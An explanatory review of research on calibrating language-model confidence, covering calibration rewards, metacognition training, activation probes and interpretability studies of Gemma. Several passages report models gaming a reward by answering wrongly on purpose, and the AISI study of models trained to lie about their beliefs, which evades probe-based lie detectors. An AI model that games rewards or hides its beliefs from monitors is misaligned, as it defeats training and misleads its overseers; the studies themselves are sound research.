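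This doesn't work with every proper scoring rule. If the reward adds the log score to correctness instead, the average reward for an honest answer is $p+p\ln p+(1-p)\ln(1-p)$.

| Chance of being right | Usual reward | With squared error | With log score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.1 | 0.10 | 0.01 | −0.23 |
| 0.3 | 0.30 | 0.09 | −0.31 |
| 0.6 | 0.60 | 0.36 | −0.07 |
| 0.9 | 0.90 | 0.81 | 0.57 |

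When the reward is correctness plus the log score, with a weight of 1 on correctness, an answer with less than about a 65% chance of being right has a lower expected reward than one that is sure to be wrong. On hard questions, a model therefore does best by giving a wrong answer on purpose. A larger weight $\lambda$ on correctness reduces the problem but never removes it, because the expected reward changes with the chance $p$ of being right at a rate of $\lambda-\ln\frac{1-p}{p}$, which is negative for small enough $p$ whatever the weight. Squared error with a weight of 1 avoids the problem, because the rate is then $2p$, which is never negative.

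Damani and colleagues checked this with a game in which a model sees up to five draws from an unknown distribution over five options and predicts the next draw. The model can also give an invalid answer with a confidence of 0. Training with the squared error produced 34% accuracy and an ECE of 0.02. Training with the log score made the model give an invalid answer almost every time, which resulted in 0% accuracy and perfect calibration. The log score did not cause this collapse on ordinary questions, where accuracy was 59.5%, compared with 62.1% for the squared error.

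Rewarding calibration alone is riskier. When the researchers took a model already trained for accuracy and dropped the correctness term from the reward, the model soon gave empty or trivial answers with a confidence of 0. Applying the calibration reward only to the text that discusses and states the confidence prevented this, but the confidence was less accurate than when they trained for correctness and calibration together.

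Training with squared error rewards improvement on very hard questions only slightly. Raising the chance of a right answer from 5% to 10% adds 0.05 to the usual expected reward but less than 0.01 to the expected squared-error reward. In the experiments, however, overall accuracy barely fell.

### Before and after training

The main experiments used Qwen2.5-7B, a base model with 7 billion parameters. One training set contained 20,000 questions from HotpotQA, where an answer requires facts from two paragraphs. Each question came with eight paragraphs. A third of the questions had both necessary paragraphs, a third had one and a third had neither, so the model often had good reason to be unsure. The other set contained 15,000 mathematics problems with numerical answers. The model reasoned, answered, discussed what might be wrong with its answer and then stated a confidence between 0 and 1.

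The researchers trained a second copy with the usual reward and asked it to state its confidence afterwards. For a stronger comparison, they fine-tuned a separate 7-billion-parameter model as a classifier to predict whether that copy's answers were right. The HotpotQA results below are for questions that came with both paragraphs needed to answer them, and the mathematics results are averages over three tests.

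| | HotpotQA accuracy | AUROC | ECE | Maths accuracy | AUROC | ECE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 39.7% | 0.54 | 0.53 | 56.1% | 0.56 | 0.39 |
| Usual reward | 63.0% | 0.50 | 0.37 | 72.9% | 0.47 | 0.26 |
| Usual reward plus classifier | 63.0% | 0.66 | 0.07 | 72.9% | 0.78 | 0.10 |
| Calibration reward | 62.1% | 0.69 | 0.03 | 72.7% | 0.67 | 0.10 |

With the usual reward, the ECE on HotpotQA fell from 0.53 to 0.37 only because accuracy rose. The model stated a confidence near 100% for almost every answer, so its ECE equaled its error rate and its AUROC was no better than chance.

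The calibration reward lowered accuracy on HotpotQA by about one percentage point, well within the margin of error, and reduced the ECE to 0.03. Its advantage over the classifier is smaller, and on mathematics the classifier had the same ECE and separated right from wrong answers better. The calibration reward achieves much of the same benefit with one model instead of two, which makes it cheaper to run.

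Both the reward and the written discussion of doubt had changed, so the researchers tested them separately. Asking the model trained with the usual reward to discuss its doubts lowered its expected calibration error (ECE) on HotpotQA only from 0.37 to 0.34. Removing the discussion from the model trained with the calibration reward raised its ECE from 0.03 to 0.09 and shortened its answers from 249 tokens to 113. The reward therefore accounted for most of the improvement in calibration.

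Rewarding abstention did less to improve calibration. When the model received 1 point for a right answer, 0.5 for "I don't know" and 0 for an error, its ECE was 0.31. This comparison is somewhat unfair, because the model had learned to abstain when unsure but was told never to abstain while its ECE was measured. Still, the best choice under this reward depends only on whether the chance of being right is above or below one half, so the reward provides no incentive to distinguish 60% from 90%.

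The calibration reward helped some models more than others. On HotpotQA, OLMo-2-7B had an ECE of 0.09 with the calibration reward and 0.38 with the usual reward. The newer Qwen3-8B had an ECE of 0.23 with the calibration reward and 0.36 with the usual one.

### Uneven transfer to other questions

Damani and colleagues then gave the model trained on HotpotQA six tests it had not trained on. Its average ECE was 0.21, compared with 0.46 for the model trained with the usual reward and 0.40 for the base model. Ordering the tests by accuracy makes it easier to see a pattern that the average conceals.

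| Test | Accuracy, calibration reward | ECE, usual reward | ECE, calibration reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| SimpleQA | 12% | 0.88 | 0.34 |
| GPQA (graduate-level science) | 42% | 0.60 | 0.16 |
| MATH-500 | 45% | 0.61 | 0.19 |
| TriviaQA | 61% | 0.38 | 0.06 |
| GSM8K | 86% | 0.20 | 0.20 |
| CommonsenseQA | 91% | 0.09 | 0.30 |

The calibration reward improved calibration most where the model was usually wrong and worsened it on CommonsenseQA, the easiest test. If the model was consistently overconfident on SimpleQA and consistently underconfident on CommonsenseQA, its average confidence was about 46% on SimpleQA, where its accuracy was 12%, and about 61% on CommonsenseQA, where its accuracy was 91%. Confidence was higher on the easier test, but by far less than accuracy was. Part of the apparent transfer is therefore a general lowering of confidence, which helps on hard tests but hurts on easy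 ones.

Lowering every confidence by the same amount can't be the whole explanation, because that would leave the AUROC unchanged. The average AUROC on the six tests was 0.68 with the calibration reward and 0.50 with the usual one, so the model also became better at telling its right answers from its wrong ones.

The researchers also checked whether the model's stated confidences contradicted each other. If a model gives several incompatible answers to one question over repeated runs, its confidences in them should add up to no more than 1. The sums were close to 1 on HotpotQA but often exceeded 1 on other questions, although by less than with the usual reward. A model can therefore be well calibrated on its training questions and still state high confidence in two answers that can't both be right.

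### One confidence for every threshold

Kalai and colleagues proposed stating a confidence threshold in each benchmark question and basing the penalty for wrong answers on it. Wu, Liu and colleagues (2026) tried to train a model this way in *Mitigating LLM Hallucination via Behaviorally Calibrated Reinforcement Learning*. They drew a random threshold $t$ for each question, stated it in the prompt and used it to score the response.

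The training did not work. Qwen3-4B-Instruct abstained about as often at a low threshold as at a high one, and it refused too many questions even at a threshold of 0, where wrong answers carry no penalty. Wu and colleagues attribute this to a noisy training signal. Part of the noise may come from the penalty, which rises from 1 at a threshold of 0.5 to 99 at 0.99. This was a preliminary experiment on one small model. The result doesn't conflict with the finding that larger models abstain more when a prompt states a higher threshold, since those models had not gone through this training.

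Their second approach takes the threshold out of the prompt. The model always answers and states a confidence $c$, and the user's software shows the answer only if $c$ is at least $t$, so one trained model can serve users with different thresholds. For training, they rescaled the rewards to 1 for a right answer, −1 for a wrong one and $2t-1$ for abstaining, which leaves the best decision at each threshold unchanged. They then averaged over all thresholds. As with a benchmark that includes each question at every threshold, the average rewards correctness and subtracts the squared error of the confidence. It equals $y-(c-y)^2$, the reward that Damani and colleagues used. Subtracting the squared error therefore amounts to preparing a model for users whose thresholds are spread evenly between 0 and 1. If more users have very low or very high thresholds, the same calculation gives a reward based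 on the log score. To keep the model from gaining by failing on purpose in that version, Wu and colleagues hold the confidence slightly above 0 and below 1 and give correctness enough weight.

A third approach takes the estimate from a second network, so the model doesn't have to state its confidence. Proximal policy optimization (PPO), a common training algorithm, already trains this network, called the critic, to predict the reward. When the reward is for correctness, the critic's prediction estimates the chance that the answer is right.

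### The comparison with GPT-5

The main test was BeyondAIME, a set of 100 very hard competition problems. To compare models, Wu and colleagues divide the share of questions answered correctly by the share answered wrongly. Their measure, the signal-to-noise gain, is the logarithm of how much this ratio improves when the system uses the confidence to abstain, averaged over all thresholds, compared with answering everything:

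$$\text{gain}=\ln\frac{\int_0^1\mathrm{Acc}(t)\,dt\,\big/\int_0^1\mathrm{Hal}(t)\,dt}{\mathrm{Acc}(0)\,/\,\mathrm{Hal}(0)}$$

Here $\mathrm{Acc}(t)$ and $\mathrm{Hal}(t)$ are the shares of right and wrong answers that the system gives at threshold $t$. The formula has a simpler reading. An answer with confidence 0.7 appears at 70% of the thresholds, so each integral adds up confidences, and the gain reduces to

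$$\text{gain}=\ln\frac{\text{mean confidence in right answers}}{\text{mean confidence in wrong answers}}$$

Of the two models with ten answers each, model A has a gain of 0 because its confidence is the same for every answer. Model B's mean confidence is 0.8 for its right answers and 0.3 for its wrong ones, so its gain is 0.98.

| BeyondAIME | Accuracy | Gain | AUROC | Smooth ECE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
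| GPT-5 | 68.0% | 0.207 | 0.71 | 0.16 |
| o4-mini | 52.7% | 0.515 | 0.74 | 0.16 |
| Qwen3-4B, before training | 29.1% | 0.084 | 0.72 | 0.63 |
| Qwen3-4B, usual reward | 36.1% | 0.101 | 0.79 | 0.56 |
| Qwen3-4B, one stated confidence | 39.5% | 0.802 | 0.90 | 0.18 |
| Qwen3-4B, confidence for each step | 38.5% | 0.806 | 0.88 | 0.17 |
| Qwen3-4B, critic | 38.7% | 1.202 | 0.88 | 0.06 |

The headline result is a gain of 0.806 for a model with 4 billion parameters, against 0.207 for GPT-5. The small model's mean confidence was about 2.2 times as high in right answers as in wrong ones, compared with about 1.2 times for GPT-5. The 0.806 came from one of five versions of the small model. Their gains ranged from 0.683 to 1.202, so all five beat GPT-5 on this measure.

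Stating extreme confidences inflates a model's result on this measure. Dividing every confidence by ten leaves the gain unchanged, and squaring them all at least doubles it in cases like B's, though this adds no information about which answers are wrong. The measure doesn't assess calibration, and on smooth ECE the version with the headline result was level with GPT-5. The small model still has a clearly higher AUROC, 0.88 to 0.71, which such rescaling doesn't affect.

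The experiment also compares a specialist with a generalist. The researchers trained the small model on competition mathematics and rewarded it for its stated confidence, but they only prompted GPT-5 to state its confidence. GPT-5 solved far more of the problems. The experiment shows that a model doesn't have to be large to give good confidence estimates in one subject. Comparing the small model with the same model trained under the usual reward (0.101) gives better evidence for the method than comparing it with GPT-5.

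Wu and colleagues found a strong relation between stated confidence and accuracy only in GPT-5 and o4-mini. In the other large models they tested, stated confidence barely varied with accuracy. This suggests that OpenAI trained its models differently, but the test results aren't enough to tell whether it used a reward of this kind.

### Confidence in single steps

The version that gave a confidence for each step of a solution was also meant to let software highlight doubtful steps. The training data contained only final answers, with no marks for individual steps, so the researchers had to combine the step confidences into one number before scoring it. Multiplying them can give a wrong solution a suitably low confidence without any single step looking doubtful. For example, ten steps at 0.8 each give a product of 0.11. Using the lowest step confidence instead forces the model to rate at least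 one step as low as the whole solution.

When GPT-5 judged the individual steps, the lowest-step method had an AUROC of 0.79 and multiplication had 0.74, compared with 0.62 before training. The critic was unsuitable for judging individual steps because it had learned to predict the outcome of the whole attempt. Its estimate dropped when the model ran into a contradiction rather than at the earlier step where the mistake occurred.

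### From mathematics to SimpleQA

Wu and colleagues tested the model trained on mathematics on SimpleQA to see whether the skill carries over to factual questions. Its smooth ECE fell from 0.82 before training to 0.46, and its AUROC rose from 0.56 to 0.70. They describe its calibration error as on a par with Gemini 2.5 Pro and Grok 4, which is true of Gemini (0.45) but not of Grok (0.31). GPT-5 had a much lower error (0.10). The critic did better than the stated confidence on mathematics but worse on SimpleQA, where its error was 0.67.

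A calibration error of 0.46 is still very large for a model that got 5.8% of the questions right. Its Brier score was 0.34, worse than the 0.05 it would have scored by stating 5.8% for every answer. The model had become less overconfident about facts and somewhat better at ranking its answers, but the chances it stated were still far from its actual chance of being right.

Damani and colleagues got very similar results in the earlier study. When they trained on mathematics, the ECE on SimpleQA was 0.54 with the calibration reward and 0.84 with the usual reward. When they trained on HotpotQA, whose questions are about facts, the ECE was 0.34. In both studies, training on mathematics removed only part of the overconfidence about facts. Training on a subject closer to the test worked better, so a developer who wants reliable confidence about medicine would be wise to include medical questions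 in the training.

### What a model learns when it learns confidence

A model could predict its accuracy by learning which kinds of question it tends to get right, or by relying on how consistently it gives the same answer. These methods usually agree, since a model that has learned the correct answer gives it consistently. They differ when a model reliably gives the same wrong answer.

In *LLMs Learn different forms of metacognition*, Yax, Palminteri and Oudeyer (2026) trained ten open models to predict their own accuracy on multiple-choice questions before answering them. The questions covered science and other academic subjects (MMLU-Pro), medicine (MedMCQA) and arithmetic, and the models answered without reasoning. The training was supervised, using a probe and a small set of extra weights, and its target was the probability that the model gave to the correct option.

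They compared the trained confidence with this target and with the consistency of the answer. If $H$ is the entropy of the probabilities over $M$ options,

$$\text{consistency}=1-\frac{H}{\ln M}$$

Consistency ranges from 0, when a model spreads its probability evenly across the options, to 1, when it puts all of it on a single option. Suppose a model gives 97% to one wrong option and 1% to each of the other three, including the right one. Its accuracy on the question is 0.01, but its consistency is 0.88. A stated confidence near 0.01 would mean that the model had learned to recognize the error, while one near 0.88 would mean that it was reporting its consistency.

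Training raised the correlation between confidence and accuracy from 0.04 to 0.73 on topics held out of the training set, though part of the difference may come from reading confidence from a probe instead of a written number. Whether confidence tracked accuracy or consistency more closely depended on the questions. When Qwen3.5-9B was trained on some areas of medicine and tested on others, its confidence had a correlation of 0.94 with consistency and 0.81 with accuracy, and it was far too confident on many questions where it reliably chose a wrong option. In arithmetic, the correlation was 0.84 with consistency and 0.99 with accuracy.

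Yax and colleagues attribute this to distance from the training data. The held-out arithmetic questions, multiplications by a one-digit number, closely resemble the other arithmetic questions, whereas ophthalmology has less in common with pathology or surgery. When models trained on arithmetic answered science or medicine questions, their confidence followed consistency, which fits this explanation. Across more than 38,000 test questions, confidence also followed accuracy less and consistency more as the questions became less like the training set.

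The order of learning supports the same conclusion. Early in training, confidence followed consistency on both familiar and new topics in science and medicine. Later, it matched accuracy almost perfectly on the training questions but still followed consistency on new topics. The models had learned how often they answered particular questions correctly, which was little help on other questions.

However, arithmetic also differs from medicine in how predictable its difficulty is. The difficulty of an arithmetic problem depends on the operation and the size of the numbers, so a model can learn a rule for its own accuracy that also holds for new problems. No such rule predicts which drug interactions a model has memorized. The experiment doesn't fully separate the two explanations, because the clearest evidence that a model's stated confidence tracks its accuracy on new questions comes only from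 arithmetic.

Under either explanation, training helps little with errors that a model repeats every time on unfamiliar questions, which semantic entropy also misses. Yax and colleagues argue that a model may hold a false belief as firmly as a true one, in which case nothing inside the model would indicate the error. Trained confidence that tracks the consistency of a model's answers is still useful, because it estimates that consistency in one run instead of ten or more.

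It is still unclear whether reinforcement learning produces the same two signals. The experiment used small models and allowed no reasoning, while the models trained with calibration rewards could reason about a specific answer before rating it. A failed check in that reasoning might reveal an error that consistency alone would not. The weak transfer to SimpleQA would be expected if those models had also learned something partly specific to their training questions, but neither study compared stated confidence with the consistency of the answers.

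### Rewarding an admission of error

OpenAI has tried rewarding a written account of an answer's faults instead of a stated probability. In *Training LLMs for Honesty via Confessions* (2025), Joglekar, Chen and colleagues trained GPT-5-Thinking to write, when asked, a confession after its answer that reports where the answer broke its instructions or misled the user. The reward for the confession depends only on its honesty and does not affect the reward for the answer, so the model can admit that it guessed without losing reward for the guess.

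In tests that included hallucination, the model often confessed when its answer contained a fault, and training made the confessions modestly more honest. Because the confession is rewarded separately from the answer, the method adds no new incentive to avoid factual errors. It can reveal a guess when the model had some sign that it was guessing, and a developer could then warn the reader or discard the answer. If the model gives a false answer as consistently as a true one, it may have no sign of the error to report.

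## Probes that read correctness from hidden activations

If a model gives the same wrong answer every time, sampled confidence and semantic entropy can't reveal the error. The model's hidden activations might still differ between that answer and a correct one. Probes test for such a difference and often find one within a single set of questions. Researchers disagree about whether a probe that predicts errors is detecting the truth of the answer or only the model's familiarity with the subject of the question.

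### How to build a probe

A language model passes each token through a stack of layers, usually a few dozen. After each layer the token has a new vector of several thousand numbers, its hidden activation. To build a correctness probe, researchers choose one token and one layer, save the vector $h$ found there for each of a few thousand marked answers, and fit a logistic regression,

$$P(\text{correct})=\frac{1}{1+e^{-(w\cdot h+b)}}$$

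where $w$ holds one weight for each number in $h$, and $b$ is an offset. The language model itself doesn't change. The researchers pick the best token and layer on a second batch of questions and report the AUROC on a third.

The probe can use anything in the activations that correlates with correctness in its training questions. Suppose half the questions ask for capital cities, where the model is right 95% of the time, and half ask for birthdays, where it is right 5% of the time. A probe that detects only the topic has an AUROC of 0.95, although it can't distinguish a right capital from a wrong one. The familiarity of a name or the model's own token probabilities could serve as similar shortcuts. Held-out questions from the same mix don't expose the shortcut, because it works on them too. Other tests can expose it, such as trying the probe on a different set of questions, comparing several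 answers to one question, or changing the activations and observing how the model's behavior changes.

### Where the signal is strongest

Orgad, Toker and colleagues (2024), in *LLMs Know More Than They Show*, tested probes on ten sets of questions and four Mistral and Llama models with 7 to 8 billion parameters. Earlier probes usually read the last token of the prompt or response. Orgad and colleagues also probed the exact answer tokens, such as "Hartford" in a long sentence about the capital of Connecticut, and used a language model to locate them. The table gives the AUROC for two of the models. WinoBias is a test of which person a pronoun refers to in sentences about occupations.

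| | Mistral: TriviaQA | WinoBias | Maths | Llama 3: TriviaQA | WinoBias | Maths |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| P(True) | 0.66 | 0.45 | 0.48 | 0.73 | 0.59 | 0.62 |
| Lowest token score in the exact answer | 0.75 | 0.53 | 0.71 | 0.79 | 0.61 | 0.89 |
| Probe, end of question | 0.76 | 0.82 | 0.72 | 0.77 | 0.80 | 0.72 |
| Probe, last token of response | 0.71 | 0.82 | 0.74 | 0.81 | 0.86 | 0.82 |
| Probe, exact answer | 0.85 | 0.92 | 0.92 | 0.83 | 0.93 | 0.95 |

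The probe on the exact answer did best throughout, but a probe at the end of the question, before the model had written anything, reached 0.76 and 0.77 on TriviaQA. Orgad and colleagues interpret this signal as information about the model's general ability to answer the question. If so, much of what the probe detects on trivia questions is about the question more than the particular answer.

The WinoBias result has another possible explanation. Its sentences either follow or go against gender stereotypes, and a model that relies on stereotypes will make most of its errors on the second type. A probe could then do well by recognizing the type of sentence.

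Orgad and colleagues also tested whether activations predict the kind of error. They sampled 30 answers to each TriviaQA question and sorted the questions by the pattern of answers. Probes identified questions that drew more than ten different answers with an AUROC of 0.84 to 0.90, but the AUROC was only 0.59 to 0.67 for questions where the same wrong answer appeared at least half the time. This is discouraging because repeated errors are the ones that sampling misses. The evidence is indirect, though, because these probes had to classify the pattern of answers, not just detect a wrong answer.

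### Moving a probe to other questions

To test transfer, Orgad and colleagues trained a probe on each of the ten question sets and tested it on the other nine. Most of the AUROCs were above 0.5, which earlier researchers had taken as a sign that models encode truth in one general way. But the measure also gave credit to probes that ranked answers backwards, and probes tested on a new set rarely did better than the lowest token score, a baseline that uses token probabilities and needs no training.

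Probes did transfer between some question sets that call on similar skills, such as recalling facts about films and answering trivia. Orgad and colleagues conclude that models have many skill-specific encodings of truth and no universal one. The same results would appear if probes combined a general confidence signal that transfers with quirks specific to each question set. AUROCs alone aren't enough to tell which account is right, but both support training a probe on the kind of question it will be used on.

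### Ranking the answers to one question

Topic and familiarity can't help a probe choose between two answers to the same question, because both answers share them. Gekhman, Ben David and colleagues (2025), in *Inside-Out*, built a definition of knowledge on this kind of comparison. For each question they take every pair of one right and one wrong answer and compute

$$K=\frac{\text{pairs in which the right answer scores higher}}{\text{all pairs}}$$

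The score can come from outside the model's computation (the probability of the answer, that probability adjusted for length, or P(True)) or from a probe on the activations. Under this definition, the model has hidden knowledge if the probe gives a higher average $K$ than every outside score.

The researchers tested three models with 7 to 9 billion parameters on about 1,700 questions about spouses, manufacturers, record labels and authors. They sampled 1,000 answers per question from each model and used a language model to judge them. If the reference answer was not among the samples, they added it. The probe had the highest $K$ in all 12 pairings of model and subject, on average 40% higher than the best outside score. The gap was 57% for Gemma but only 14% for Llama, mainly because Llama's P(True) was already good.

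One question was about who makes the Volvo B58, a bus that shares the name B58 with a BMW engine. Gemma gave "BMW" a probability of 0.76 and "Volvo" 0.01. The candidates included two right answers ("Volvo" and "Volvo Buses") and four wrong ones, which makes eight pairs of one right and one wrong answer. The answer's probability ranked three pairs correctly, P(True) five and the probe all eight. Despite this perfect $K$, the probe's scores were not usable as confidences, because it gave "Volvo Buses" only 0.47 and "Volvo" 0.08, and a detector with a threshold of 0.5 would have rejected both.

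The most surprising claim is that in 9% of the questions, the probe ranked the right answer above every wrong one even though the model never produced it in 1,000 attempts. Luck might account for some of these cases. All the sampled answers were wrong in 56% of the questions, so the 9% is about a sixth of those, and random scores would also rank one right answer above five wrong ones a sixth of the time. The evidence is therefore much stronger for a question for which the model gave hundreds of different names than for one like the Volvo question, which had only a handful of candidates. The overall gap in $K$ doesn't have this problem, since chance would not favour the probe in every pairing.

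Hidden knowledge was also hard to use. Choosing the answer with the highest probe score from 1,000 samples raised average accuracy from 21.2% to 23.7%. A perfect judge choosing from the same samples would have reached 44.3%, so the probe missed many right answers. Gekhman and colleagues suggest that the model may have produced some of those by guessing. When Orgad and colleagues used a probe to choose among 30 samples, accuracy rose by 30 to 40 percentage points on some groups of questions where the model showed no preference for the right answer, but rose little where the model was already mostly right.

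### Familiar names and the decision to answer

The strongest evidence that a signal affects a model's behavior comes from changing that signal. Ferrando, Obeso and colleagues (2024) did this in *Do I Know This Entity?* with signals of familiarity in Gemma 2. They sorted basketball players, films, cities and songs into known ones, for which the model got at least two facts right, and unknown ones, for which it got every fact wrong, and dropped the rest.

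They then used sparse autoencoders, separate networks that rewrite an activation as a sum of a few directions chosen from a very large set:

$$h\approx b+\sum_j a_j d_j$$

For any one token, most of the strengths $a_j$ are zero, so researchers can look up what activates a given direction. Across all four types, some directions were active almost only on known names and others almost only on unknown ones. For example, a known-name direction responds to "Michael Jordan" and an unknown-name direction to the misspelling "Michael Joordan". The directions that best separated the two groups were in the middle layers.

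To intervene, Ferrando and colleagues added a multiple of one direction to the activations at the end of the name and at the tokens that close the question:

$$h\leftarrow h+\alpha d_j$$

The researchers asked the 2-billion-parameter chat model 100 questions about unknown entities. Adding the unknown-name direction made it refuse nearly every time, and also made it refuse a question about a well-known player. Adding the known-name direction slightly reduced refusals, and in one case led the model to invent facts about Wilson Brown, a player who doesn't exist. Random directions served as a control. The effects were similar but weaker in the 9-billion-parameter Gemma and in Llama 3.1 8B.

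The added vector was about twice as long as the activation itself. An intervention that large shows that the direction can cause a refusal, but not how much it contributes at its normal strength. Ferrando and colleagues got better evidence on that point by altering the weights so that no part of the model could write in the unknown-name direction. Refusals then fell sharply.

The same directions affect recall. Some attention heads fetch facts about a person or film from the tokens of the name, and they attend more to known names. Adding the unknown-name direction reduced that attention even when the name was known. The autoencoders were trained on the activations of the base model, which had not been trained to refuse, so post-training seems to have repurposed an existing familiarity signal.

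Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025), in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, describe a related mechanism in Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small commercial model from Anthropic. In their account, the model refuses to answer by default, and features that respond to known entities suppress the refusal. The mechanism misfires when a familiar name activates these features but the model lacks the fact requested. For example, a famous physicist's name in a question about his or her grandmother could switch off the refusal, and the model would then make up an answer. Lindsey and colleagues tested their accounts by suppressing or injecting features and observing changes in the output. Their tracing method gave a satisfying explanation for only about a quarter of the prompts they tried, so other hallucinations may arise differently.

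This mechanism would explain why a model can decline a question about an obscure person and still make confident errors about celebrities. A probe that had learned to detect familiarity instead of correctness would do well on a test with many obscure names, but it would give high scores to those errors about celebrities.

Ferrando and colleagues therefore looked separately for a direction that predicts errors among the questions a chat model does answer. The best one, read just before the answer began, had an AUROC of 0.73. On ordinary text, it is active in passages about undisclosed facts, such as the cause of a fire still under investigation. This suggests that the direction represents missing information in general, which helps predict errors but does not show whether a particular answer is true.

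### Reading the path through the layers

Most probes read one layer. Eusebi, Herzog and colleagues (2026), in *Reading Calibrated Uncertainty from Language Model Trajectories*, asked whether tracking how a model reaches its answer across layers reveals more. In each layer, a component called the MLP adds a vector to the model's running state. Eusebi and colleagues treat the successive sums of these vectors as a path and describe it with eleven features per layer, such as the size of each step, the change in direction, and how closely the step points towards the end of the path. A sparse logistic regression combines these features with the probability of the top answer. Some features overlap, and two are numerically identical, but a 32-layer model still supplies several hundred inputs.

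The tests covered nine models with 3 to 72 billion parameters and five sets of 10,000 multiple-choice questions. They measured the area under the risk-coverage curve, the average risk over all levels of coverage. The path features beat the top answer's probability in 41 of 45 pairings of model and question set. Gains were largest where that probability ranked answers worst. With Llama-3.1-8B, the area fell from 42.2% to 21.1% on questions about document summaries, but only from 26.5% to 22.7% on MMLU.

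A probe on the full hidden states from every layer did slightly worse than the path features on MMLU (24.6%) and much better on the summaries (13.0%). The path features therefore lose a good deal of information on some tasks, but they are easier to inspect. Errors tended to come with an unusually large step near the output on summaries, and with a sideways drift around the middle layers on reading comprehension.

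These differences between tasks also limit the method. Eusebi and colleagues fit a new probe for every model and task, and when they left one question set out of training, the probe predicted correctness better than the top answer's probability in only some cases. They cite a 2025 finding by Azizian and colleagues that the directions separating true from false are largely orthogonal across tasks, so a direction that works for one task carries little information about another.

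Liang, Ceccatelli and colleagues (2026), in *Where Is Uncertainty Observed?*, measured how much internal signals add to what sampling provides. They started with semantic features of 20 sampled answers, then added token probabilities, hidden states and finally each component's update to the hidden state. At every stage they trained a classifier to predict whether the model's main answer was right. The table gives the AUROC for Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct.

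| | Qwen: TriviaQA | PopQA | Llama: TriviaQA | PopQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sampled meanings | 0.871 | 0.922 | 0.882 | 0.893 |
| + token probabilities | 0.884 | 0.929 | 0.894 | 0.899 |
| + hidden states | 0.908 | 0.965 | 0.899 | 0.907 |
| + component updates | 0.910 | 0.960 | 0.900 | 0.913 |

On PopQA, the extra inputs slightly lowered Qwen's result at the last stage. In principle, each addition can only help, since the model computes its token probabilities from its hidden states, which therefore contain at least as much information. In practice, a classifier may not learn to use that information.

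Adding token probabilities and hidden states to sampled meanings produced a gain of at most 0.043 across three models and three question sets. The gain was small, but the classifier using only sampled meanings was already strong because, unlike semantic entropy, it learned from marked answers. Hidden states helped most with confident errors, which is consistent with earlier work on combining a probe with entropy. A probe needs only one run of the model, so a developer might prefer it even where 20 samples would do nearly as well.

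### Whether activations encode truth

Herrmann and Levinstein (2024) argue in *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs* that predicting correctness is not enough to show that a probe has found what a model believes. They made a similar case earlier in *Still No Lie Detector for Language Models*. Their main example is a probe that Azaria and Mitchell trained in 2023 to separate true sentences from false ones. It did not generalize at all to negated sentences, even after some training on others.

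Beliefs should be roughly coherent. If a probe gives 0.9 to both "Paris is the capital of France" and "Paris is not the capital of France", it is responding to something the two sentences share. Herrmann and Levinstein don't require perfect coherence, which people also lack, only enough for the word "belief" to be useful.

In *Did you lie?* (2026), researchers at the UK's AI Security Institute found a similar weakness with a different method. They tested two activation probes on 13 models trained to state the opposite of what they believed, and verified the hidden beliefs from the models' written reasoning. Both probes did much worse on these models than on models that had only been prompted to lie. A language model that read the written reasoning still had a balanced accuracy of 0.82, partly because the researchers had selected beliefs that were visible there. The researchers conclude that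 current lie detectors can't support high-confidence claims about what a model believes. Lying is different from hallucinating, but a probe that detects what a model believes should have passed this test.

Those who expect better probes to succeed can reply that each failure shows only the limits of one probe. Most probes are linear, read a single layer and are trained on one narrow set of examples, and Orgad and colleagues suggest that more varied training data could improve transfer. Gekhman and colleagues' rankings are the best support for this position, since familiarity with the question can't produce them. A model could also plausibly contain a fact without stating it, because pretraining rewards likely text and the most likely continuation is sometimes false.

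For some facts, improving the probe cannot help. If a stranger's birthday is missing from the training text, the activations contain no information about it, so the expected $K$ is 0.5 for any probe. The probe could still achieve a high AUROC by learning that answers about unfamiliar names are usually wrong. Both sides would therefore predict a good AUROC.

The views differ on facts that appear in the training text only once or twice. An experiment could distinguish the two views by training a model on text about invented people with random birthdays. The text would state each person's birthday 0, 1, 10 or 100 times, and mention everyone equally often in other sentences so that all the names were equally familiar. For each person, researchers would give the model the right date and several wrong ones, and compute $K$ both from token probabilities and from a probe trained on data about other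 people.

With no mentions, $K$ should be 0.5, and a higher value would indicate a flaw in the design. A single mention is the informative case. If the probe's $K$ were well above 0.5 while $K$ computed from token probabilities stayed near 0.5, the model would have stored the date without being able to produce it. If the probe's $K$ stayed at 0.5 even with larger probes and more training examples, the model probably did not store the date.

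Another group of people could be used to test whether the probe reads truth or only how strongly the model has learned an association. The text would give the right date for each person once, in a source that is accurate about everyone else, and a wrong date ten times, in a source that is often mistaken. The probe should score the right date higher if it reads truth, and the wrong date higher if it reads the strength of the association.

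## How Gemma 3 forms a confidence rating and uses confidence to abstain

Probes alone can't show whether a model uses the information they find in its activations. In two 2026 studies, Dharshan Kumaran and colleagues at Google DeepMind tested this for confidence by changing the activations of Gemma 3 27B, an open model from their own company. One study examined the confidence the model states, and the other examined its decision to abstain.

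### An evaluation before the request

When a prompt asks a model for its confidence, the model might work out a rating then, or it might retrieve an evaluation of its answer that it has already made. *How do LLMs Compute Verbal Confidence?* (Kumaran, Conmy and colleagues, 2026) tests which of these Gemma does. Gemma first answered questions from TriviaQA. It then saw each question again with its own answer and chose one of ten ratings, from "No chance" to "Almost certain", without reasoning. Gemma got 77.4% of the questions right, and its ratings had an ECE of 0.12 and an AUROC of 0.71.

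The two most important tokens in this prompt are the line break right after the answer and the colon after which the model writes its rating. The request for a rating comes between them. Each activation can depend only on the tokens up to that point, so the activation at the line break can't depend on the request. If changing that activation changes the rating, the model had begun to evaluate the answer before it reached the request.

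### Steering, patching, noising and swapping

Steering adds a fixed vector to an activation. To build the vector, the researchers averaged the activations for 25 answers that Gemma rated "Almost certain" and subtracted the average for 25 that it rated "No chance". All 50 answers were correct, so the vector reflects the rating rather than correctness. They added or subtracted the vector at one token in one layer, at 6% or 15% of the activation's usual length. This intervention is far weaker than the one Ferrando and colleagues used on Gemma 2.

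Steering moved the ratings up or down most strongly in layers 21 to 25 of Gemma's 62 when applied at the line break, and in layers 30 to 35 when applied at the colon. This order is consistent with an evaluation that forms at the line break and reaches the colon afterwards. Steering the token right after the line break had no effect on the ratings.

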